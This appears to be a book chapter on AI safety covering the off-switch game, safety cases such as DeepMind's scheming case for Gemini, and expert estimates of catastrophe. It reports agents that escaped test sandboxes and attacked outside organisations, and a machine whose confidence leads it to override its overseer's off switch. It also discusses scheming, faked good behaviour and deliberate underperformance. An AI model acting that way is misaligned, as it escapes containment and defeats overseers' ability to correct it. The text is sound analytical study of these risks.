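Adding an objective takes little effort. Suppose a fraudster writes a short program that drafts 1,000 messages to a pensioner, queries the Predictor for the probability that each will persuade him to send money, and sends the one with the highest probability. The Predictor has no goals and its answers are honest, but together with the program it forms a very persuasive agent. The guardrail could withhold those answers, but a fraudster with a private copy of the system could remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of goal-seeking, and that feeding the system's answers and new observations into its next question would turn it into an agent. In 2026 they explicitly excluded deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the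 Predictor from their guarantee.

Predictions can also change events when nobody intends harm. If the system predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, whereas if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and the bank survives. Both predictions would be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should give. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, though that answer may be wrong once people read it. In the 2026 version, the surrounding code chooses between such predictions using criteria that people can check, but somebody has to write those criteria. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

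### An off switch that a machine would leave alone

A machine with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show how a different kind of goal could remove this reason. Their machine's goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

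Say the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. The machine doesn't know which it will be, but the person does. The expected value of each choice, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

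The machine does best by deferring to the person and leaving the switch enabled, because the person will stop the action exactly when it would do harm.

People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

With an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5, compared with 2 for acting at once. At 40%, both are worth 2. Above 40%, the machine calculates that it would serve the person better by ignoring them.

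The machine's own confidence matters just as much. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. The advantage of deferring over acting is therefore

10 × (1 − p − e)

When the stakes are equal either way, a machine that leans towards acting should defer to a person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the machine is 99% sure, the person's error rate must be below 1%. If it is certain, deferring to a perfect person gains nothing, and deferring to a fallible one can only make the outcome worse.

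This is fine if the machine's confidence is justified. But suppose the machine is 99% sure that its action would be good when the true chance is 60%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so it acts. At the true odds, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5. By its own estimate, the machine has no reason to respect an off switch when it is confidently wrong, which is when the switch is most valuable.

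The game addresses accidents and loss of control. It doesn't protect against misuse, because the person at the switch may want to cause harm. It also assumes that developers know how to build a machine that aims at a person's good and stays appropriately uncertain about what that good is. Developers usually train agents to complete tasks and score well, and an agent that aims only to maximize its score gains nothing from a person's veto.

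The person must also be able to judge the proposal. If the invented laboratory's research agent submits 10,000 lines of code, a tired employee may do little better than guess. With a 50% error rate, deferring is worth only 1 in the example, so a machine that followed the calculation would go ahead without permission. Its developers might well still prefer it to wait, since they can't be sure its probabilities are right. They would need a machine that accepts correction even when it expects correction to make things worse, which the game doesn't provide.

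### Agents that got out of their tests

Isolating an agent doesn't require knowing what it wants. If it can't reach the outside world, it can't attack anything there or copy itself elsewhere, however badly its training went. The laboratory's director relied on this but overlooked that the agent could reach the outside world through the staff and its output. Isolation also requires a barrier without gaps, and in 2026 the barriers at two leading AI companies had gaps.

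The July break-in at Hugging Face came from a test of hacking skills that involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked. An ordinary interest in a test score and a gap in the barrier were apparently enough to lead to the attack, without any hostility towards people.

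The number of agents matters too. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 11%. If the agents can communicate, the one that finds it can tell the rest. An engineer who tested the barrier against only one agent would miss both effects.

An off switch would have been little help because OpenAI learned of its agents' probable role too late to use one. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

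Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations in tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had wrongly assumed that the tests were set up correctly. In September, Reuters reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident.

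We can't infer from these incidents how often isolation fails, because we don't know how many tests ran without trouble. Tests of hacking skills are also a hard case for isolation, since the testers ask the agents to break into things. An agent that sorts invoices would have less reason to look for a way out. But developers most need isolation when they test dangerous abilities such as hacking.

OpenAI's repairs after July did not prevent another lapse. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the affected run, and it later paused other work with its most capable models.

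## What would a justified safety claim look like?

The barriers in these tests had gaps, and most others probably do too, so developers usually want more than one. Suppose the invented laboratory puts three safeguards between its research agent and the outside world. A filter scans the programs the agent writes, a monitor watches what the agent does on the cluster, and an employee reviews every program before it leaves the building. Each safeguard misses a harmful program 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same program is

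0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

So three fairly poor safeguards together fail only 0.1% of the time. Engineers call this defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason pictured it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

### When safeguards fail together

Safeguards fail together more often than chance would suggest if their weaknesses have the same origin. In a common-cause failure, one cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, if nobody at the laboratory has thought of a certain type of flaw, the filter's rules, the monitor's training and the employee's checklist will all omit it.

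Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from this shared cause. It is then present 1% of the time, and all three safeguards fail. The other 99% of the time, each fails separately at a rate of about 9.1%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The sum is

P(all three fail) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

This is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the first term. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would only reduce it to about 1.0%. Halving the share of failures from the common cause would reduce it to 0.6%.

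Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, they will all fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time.

Dung and Mai then ask which alignment methods (ways to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend) are likely to fail together. They reason from published research about how each of seven methods would fare under seven conditions that might make a method fail. They ran no experiments and call their analysis exploratory.

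Their main finding concerns the three methods that are cheapest to use today. In the first, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they like. In the second, another AI does the rating, following written principles. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that the same five conditions could defeat all three:

- The model's abilities jump suddenly or go far beyond its supervisor's.
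- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A developer who combines these three methods therefore gets much less protection than the number of layers suggests. Bengio's Scientist AI avoids most of the shared weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong incentive not to use it. They see more immediate promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is faking. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a network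 that correspond to ideas such as honesty. This avoids most of the weaknesses of debate. But Dung and Mai find that both methods, like every other method except Scientist AI, could still fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations.

A mediocre safeguard can add more protection than a good one if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the laboratory's filter misses 10% of harmful programs. Adding a second filter that misses 5%, all of them among those the first one misses, lowers the share that gets past both to 5%. Adding instead a check that misses 30%, independently of the first filter, lowers it to 3%.

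Dung and Mai cover only training and design, not monitoring or other outside controls. Outside controls are likely to fail for different reasons, since disconnecting a cable works however a model generalises. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers that differ in what they observe, which models they use and who has authority over them. At the laboratory, a filter and a monitor that both read the agent's own logs would miss the same actions if the agent could edit those logs. Two monitors built from one model would make the same mistakes, and if one manager controlled all three safeguards, that manager could switch them all off under pressure.

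The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that layers of safeguards "may be needed" to prevent certain harms. One of its examples combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a monitor. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the report sorts measures into four layers: training, deployment, monitoring after release, and the resilience of society. The report finds that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before but still fairly often, and that there is little evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses. So nobody has good figures to replace the 10% in the example, let alone the tenth that comes from a shared cause. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which work well in combination, but warned that layers of safeguards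 are unlikely to be enough by themselves because they focus on preventing accidents.

### The parts of a safety case

A developer who relies on layers has to show that each one works and that they don't share a serious weakness. A safety case sets this out so that other people can check it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* traces the format to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, adopted it later. In 2024, *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, adapted it to advanced AI. Each case covers a particular system in a particular setting for a limited "deployment window". Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

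Lee and colleagues describe the three basic parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. The evidence consists of facts people can trust, such as test results. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and is the part people most often leave out.

Suppose the laboratory's director withdraws the announcement that the agent can't do any harm and claims instead that, over the next three months, version 3 of the agent has less than a 1% chance of getting a deliberately hidden flaw into software that anyone uses outside the laboratory. The director argues that software can leave only through the employee review, that reviewers miss fewer than 1 in 200 hidden flaws, and that the agent will try at most twice. The evidence is transfer records and a trial in which reviewers caught all 600 flaws that a colleague had planted.

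A defeater is a specific doubt that would undo one of these steps if it were true. For example, the reviewers may have known about the trial and looked harder than usual. The laboratory could address that by planting flaws in their normal work without telling them. It is harder to explain why the agent would try only twice. If the director can't explain this, an honest safety case lists it as an open doubt.

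The director also has to say how much confidence the argument deserves. The 1% is the risk if the argument is sound, but most of the real risk may come from the chance that it isn't, as the collider reports showed. Finally, the claim needs conditions and an expiry date. This one would lapse after three months, or earlier if the laboratory retrained the agent, gave it new tools or sent the reviewers so many programs that they had to hurry. A business that rents its model from an AI company may not know when a condition no longer holds. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update a model without notice, which leaves the customer with a safety case for a system it no longer uses.

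*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises much of the work on AI safety cases for starting too late. AI researchers tend to write the case when they already have a model they want to release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before training would at least move the work earlier.

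### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind in 2025. Phuong and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it would also need basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use it.
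2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

This is an inability argument. DeepMind accepted that the model might have bad goals but argued that it couldn't act on them successfully. The company therefore didn't have to prove that the model's goals were good, which nobody knows how to do.

Six outside reviewers, with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, then examined the case. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of one person's work. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of people who write safety cases. They report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

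The reviewers first found that the claim itself was unclear because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, its researchers had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

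The setting was unclear too. DeepMind applied the case to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, so an agent working across the whole company would have far more ways to do damage. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. Nor could they tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

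### Two accidents and eleven tests

DeepMind's first step relies on comparing AI with employees. It argues that companies' ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled staff from sabotaging them, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. The reviewers cited two accidents in response.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases nobody was hiding anything, but one bad change got past the ordinary controls in a place where it could do enormous damage.

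Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm, so only CrowdStrike qualifies. But one example refutes the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The accidents are weaker evidence about scheming, because a saboteur can't count on the controls failing when needed. Still, an AI agent that submits code all day gets many chances, and it may need only one change to be accepted. DeepMind had itself noted that AI agents might have more opportunities than people and so need less stealth.

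The second step relies on tests. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not reliably stealthy or aware of its situation on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported DeepMind's conclusion that it lacked these abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one puzzle, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the results are much less informative than those of eleven independent tests would be. A model might also fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. In real use, instructions, stored memory or documents might give it the information that it failed to work out for itself in the tests. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose.

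DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months. The reviewers point out that during those months the company would be working to improve some of the abilities DeepMind says the model lacks, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful. A three-month review would also use up most of the four-month period.

### Praise and a partial reply

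The reviewers also praised the argument's clear structure, the thoughtful tests, which DeepMind had made public, and the company's unusual openness about the argument's weak points. They could do the review only because DeepMind had published its safety case, and they think every leading developer should publish one. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

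DeepMind had a small part in the review. Before it began, Mary Phuong, the safety case's lead author, clarified what the main claim was meant to cover, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It doesn't mention scheming, although the supporting argument is about scheming. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. The wording was therefore not careless, but it makes the claim depend even more on oversight, for which DeepMind had offered little evidence.

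The reviewers judged the safety case as a basis for deployment, though they accept that DeepMind may have meant it only as research. It did well as research because it was clear enough for outsiders to find its faults. But as a reason to deploy a system across Google, it supports a much narrower claim than its top-level one.

### RobotCorp and the 1 in 10,000

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. The main claim is that the agent, including any updates to it, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of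 more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

They first considered reusing DeepMind's safety case, but it didn't fit, partly because its billion-dollar threshold is far too high for a company that can't accept one death. DeepMind had also assumed its own oversight, which customers don't get when they buy the model.

So they divided the 1 in 10,000 among the possible causes:

| Cause of harm | Largest acceptable chance |
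|---|---|
| A person's malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

For scheming, the draft assumes that the agent may have bad goals and relies mainly on two sets of safeguards. RobotCorp would check the code the agent writes before adding it to the product, and physical limits on the robots would prevent injury even if harmful code got through. The checks have to work against an agent that writes code as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can spread an attack over many small changes.

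Barrett and colleagues specify the evidence RobotCorp would need. Engineers would plant harmful changes and count how many the checks caught, including attacks split across two to five separate changes. They would measure whether different checking tools missed the same things. Only one of two groups of reviewers would see the agent's explanation of its code, to test whether the explanation made them miss faults. Someone would set off a real alarm and time how long it took to shut the agent down. If the model, its software or its permissions changed, the agent could only propose code until the company had tested the new version.

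Some invented numbers show why the question about missing the same things matters so much. Suppose the agent makes one attempt to plant harmful code in the three months. The code checks miss it 1 time in 200, and the physical limits fail to prevent injury 1 time in 200. If the two are independent, the chance of harm is

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

This just meets the target. By the rule of three, about 600 trials without a failure would support each safeguard's claimed failure rate, while testing the two together as a single system would take about 120,000. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures came from a shared cause, the chance of harm would be about 1 in 1,900, roughly twenty times too high. To rule that out by testing alone, RobotCorp would need the 120,000 trials. Otherwise, it needs another reason to think the safeguards are independent. A mechanical limit on a robot arm's force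 is a good one, because it works regardless of what the software does. That reason would be weaker if engineers had used the agent's calculations to set the limit.

The draft has several gaps, most of which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. They have not gathered the evidence, and they list 18 defeaters, including that nobody has explained where the 1 in 10,000 comes from. They say they have not yet divided the allowance for scheming between harmful product code and the agent's other actions inside the company, but the draft assigns all of it to product code. The claim covers three months, but the definition counts harm over the robots' lifetime. When they compared the draft with British government guidance on disloyal employees, they found they hadn't considered that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider.

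RobotCorp's managers had planned to deploy the model for general use. As doubts accumulated, the team limited the plan to one coding agent and added safeguards. The draft now supports only a decision to pay for more safeguards and evidence, and it contains no claim that the agent is safe to deploy.

### Bias and false precision

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they may look for evidence that supports going ahead and stop when they have enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", when a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what a company had already decided to do. They reply that a good case collects evidence about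 risks throughout development. That is how the method should work, but a company in a hurry can still produce the document without collecting the evidence properly.

Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody involved understands the system. They suggest checking whether a document leaves out awkward facts, plays down disagreements among experts, or makes its argument work only by narrowing the definition of the system. They also suggest testing whether the person who approves a system can defend the safety case without AI help and find the fault in a plausible but flawed AI-written argument. They have designed such tests but have not tried them on anyone.

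Outside review is the most direct remedy for bias. The DeepMind reviewers each read the case alone before discussing it, so that they wouldn't all follow the first opinion. Their combined notes from that first reading already covered many of the problems they later worked out in detail, which suggests that even a quick outside review could be worth having. Reviewers would need more than a public paper, though, since these reviewers never saw a full description of the system or its oversight. They recommend that companies show confidential evidence to trusted reviewers and tell everyone else that it exists and what part it plays in the argument.

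Reviewers can also write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to justify its conclusion. The team wrote three about Gemini 2.5 Pro, covering the tests, human oversight and the lack of evidence about how DeepMind develops its models. A counter-case has to show that a step the conclusion depends on is unsupported, not that disaster will happen. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected a related idea, the "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous. That rejection is not strong evidence against counter-cases, because the risk case's inventors meant it to replace the safety case, whereas a counter-case responds to one.

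False precision is harder to fix, because removing the figures makes a claim hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI companies' safety policies typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. RobotCorp's figure is useful as a target even without a derivation, because engineers can use it to work out how well each safeguard must perform. Presenting it as a measurement would be misleading. The DeepMind reviewers considered putting numbers on the strength of the evidence, but the inputs were too subjective and the tests overlapped, so they used five verbal grades instead, such as "moderate" and "weak" support.

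A safety case can include the doubts that remain, whether or not it contains figures. DeepMind listed many of its doubts but did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to keep a list of what they don't understand and mark whether the decision depends on each item. An executive may not need to know how a particular test works if only its result matters. If the decision depends on something the executive doesn't understand, they must resolve that gap, give good reasons for trusting someone who understands it, or not approve the system.

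## How should an uncertain chance of catastrophe enter the decision?

After reading an honest safety case, the director of the invented laboratory has a list of doubts and must still decide whether to run the next, stronger version of the agent. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI cover nearly the whole range from one in a billion to nine in ten, and some of the people who make them admit that they are guessing. The decision would be easy if everyone agreed on a figure at either end of that range.

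### What the experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

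The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts about a narrower event, in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. In its May and June 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, and at 10% if AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimates without either assumption as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

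Estimates are much higher when the threshold for "catastrophe" is lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which MIT researchers questioned 272 experts. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to do that much harm by 2030. This need not contradict the 0.3%, since a $100 billion loss is far less severe than 800 million deaths. The institute's own panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

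Individual estimates differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects figures from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% and gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. That month, according to Inc. Russia, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. We can't rank these people by how worried they are, because their estimates cover different events,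 periods and conditions.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question in AI Impacts' wording, and the median answer was 10%. The models learned from much of the same text, which presumably includes reports of the human surveys, so their answers shouldn't be counted as 241 independent opinions.

### What wording and selection do to the figures

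The survey question covered both human extinction and a permanent loss of power that people survive, but people often report the result as if it covered only extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher gives the median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

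The answer format may also affect people's estimates. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its survey, because researchers have seen the effect only once and someone who means 0.0001% would probably write 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't. These are fair points, but they don't show that people who write "5%" can tell a 5% chance from a 2% one.

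The same researchers are inconsistent about dates. In the December 2024 survey, the median year for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, while for the automation of every occupation it was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years between two similar questions in the previous survey. If a change of wording can move an answer by half a century, the answers about extinction are probably imprecise too.

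Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to a Harvard audience before an event about this risk. The average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Some of the most alarming recent warnings also come from a small circle. In November 2026 Christiano saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and two others, and observes that most of their community expects such dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

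AI Impacts tries to avoid this bias by inviting everyone it can reach who published at six leading venues, and by not mentioning risk in the invitation. In 2023 the researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so a few very worried researchers can't have produced it. But only 10% of those invited replied in the latest round, and staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less.

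In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked over 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while about 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. The two results are compatible, because a person can think catastrophe fairly likely in the long run and still worry more about fraud this year. But it is strange to believe there is a 10% chance of extinction and not rank it near the top of one's worries. Many respondents may give the number when asked but otherwise seldom think about it.

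### Why rough guesses still count

Forecasters earn trust by making predictions that other people can score. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this doesn't work for predictions of human extinction, since nobody could check the result. He quotes Hinton, who called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

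Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They write that if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without seeing their evidence. They argue that estimates of AI extinction risk look like the output of a tested method, but no such method exists. They support forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but they object to using these figures to make policy.

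Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI progress over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. The institute's panel thinks a catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so experts who expect too little progress may be underestimating the overall risk. But their errors about speed don't show whether they are right about how dangerous fast progress would be.

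AI Impacts gives two reasons to listen to researchers anyway. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI are worried, although the public used to be told that none were. Second, every policy, including doing nothing, relies on a guess about the future, and many informed guesses are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. Bengio trusts the survey median about as much as he trusts economists' long-term forecasts, and thinks it should influence policy without determining it.

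We can't tell from the surveys whether the risk is 2% or 10%, but they make it hard to treat the risk as negligible. Anyone who puts it below one in a million has to explain why about three quarters of the surveyed researchers gave estimates that are at least 10,000 times too high. There might be an explanation, but it isn't enough to say that the researchers are only guessing, because guesses can also be too low.

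### Three rules, one table

Suppose the director draws up a table of what the next step is worth, in invented units:

| | The safeguard holds | The safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 70 | 20 |

If the safeguard would have held, the laboratory loses 30 by pausing, because the benefits arrive later. If it would have failed, pausing avoids the disaster, but the laboratory gets only 20 because it has to spend years on repairs.

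A director who is willing to put a probability p on failure can compare expected values:

- continuing: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p
- pausing: 70 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 70 − 50p

Pausing is better when 1,050p is more than 30, that is, when p is above about 2.9%. At 2%, continuing is worth 78 and pausing is worth 69. At 10%, continuing is worth −10 and pausing is worth 65.

The director can't take p directly from a survey, because the surveys cover every AI system anyone will ever build, while p is the chance that one safeguard fails on one system. The −1,000 is just as hard to justify. If the loss were 100,000, pausing would be better at any p above 0.03%. So two people who agree on p could still disagree about whether to pause, because they disagree about how bad the outcome would be.

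Other rules need no probabilities, which makes them attractive under deep uncertainty, when no probability is well supported. One such rule, maximin, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 for continuing and 20 for pausing, so maximin favours pausing.

Under minimax regret, the director chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret. Regret is how much worse off the director is than with the best choice for the way things turned out. If the safeguard holds, continuing brings no regret and pausing brings a regret of 30. If it fails, continuing brings a regret of 1,020 and pausing brings none. The director should therefore again pause under this rule, since the maximum regret is 30 for pausing and 1,020 for continuing.

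Both rules favour pausing at any probability of failure above zero, even one in a trillion. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who followed maximin would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane might crash. Ignoring the probability is a mistake if we have some idea of it, and the surveys give us some idea, although they are poor evidence.

### Add a rival

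The table assumes that nothing else happens if the laboratory pauses. It could include a third state, in which a less careful rival builds the system first unless the laboratory does. In that state, continuing yields 100 and pausing yields −1,000.

Maximin no longer distinguishes between the options, because the worst outcome of both is −1,000. Minimax regret now favours continuing, because the maximum regret from continuing is still 1,020, while the maximum from pausing is 1,100, which occurs if the rival causes a disaster.

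A small change in the payoffs can reverse these verdicts. If the rival's disaster were slightly smaller, at −900, the maximum regret from pausing would fall to 1,000 and pausing would again be the better choice under both rules. Neither rule uses the probability that the rival exists. A director who adopts them to avoid inventing probabilities still relies on invented payoffs and on someone's choice of which states to include in the table.

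An expected-value calculation includes the rival's likelihood. With a 10% chance of the third state, the laboratory should pause only if its own safeguard has more than about a 13% chance of failing, up from 2.9%. No decision rule can determine how often real developers face such a rival, or whether continuing would stop one.

### The precautionary principle

Bengio argues that when the stakes are this high and the uncertainty this great, rational decision-making leads to the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved that serious harm is likely.

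The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Hardly anyone rejects this form, which removes one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify how much action to take.

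The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a strong form of the precautionary principle, which holds that an activity should not go ahead if people do not fully understand its potential harmful effects. Applied to AI, this rule would end most research on advanced systems, since nobody fully understands even the current ones.

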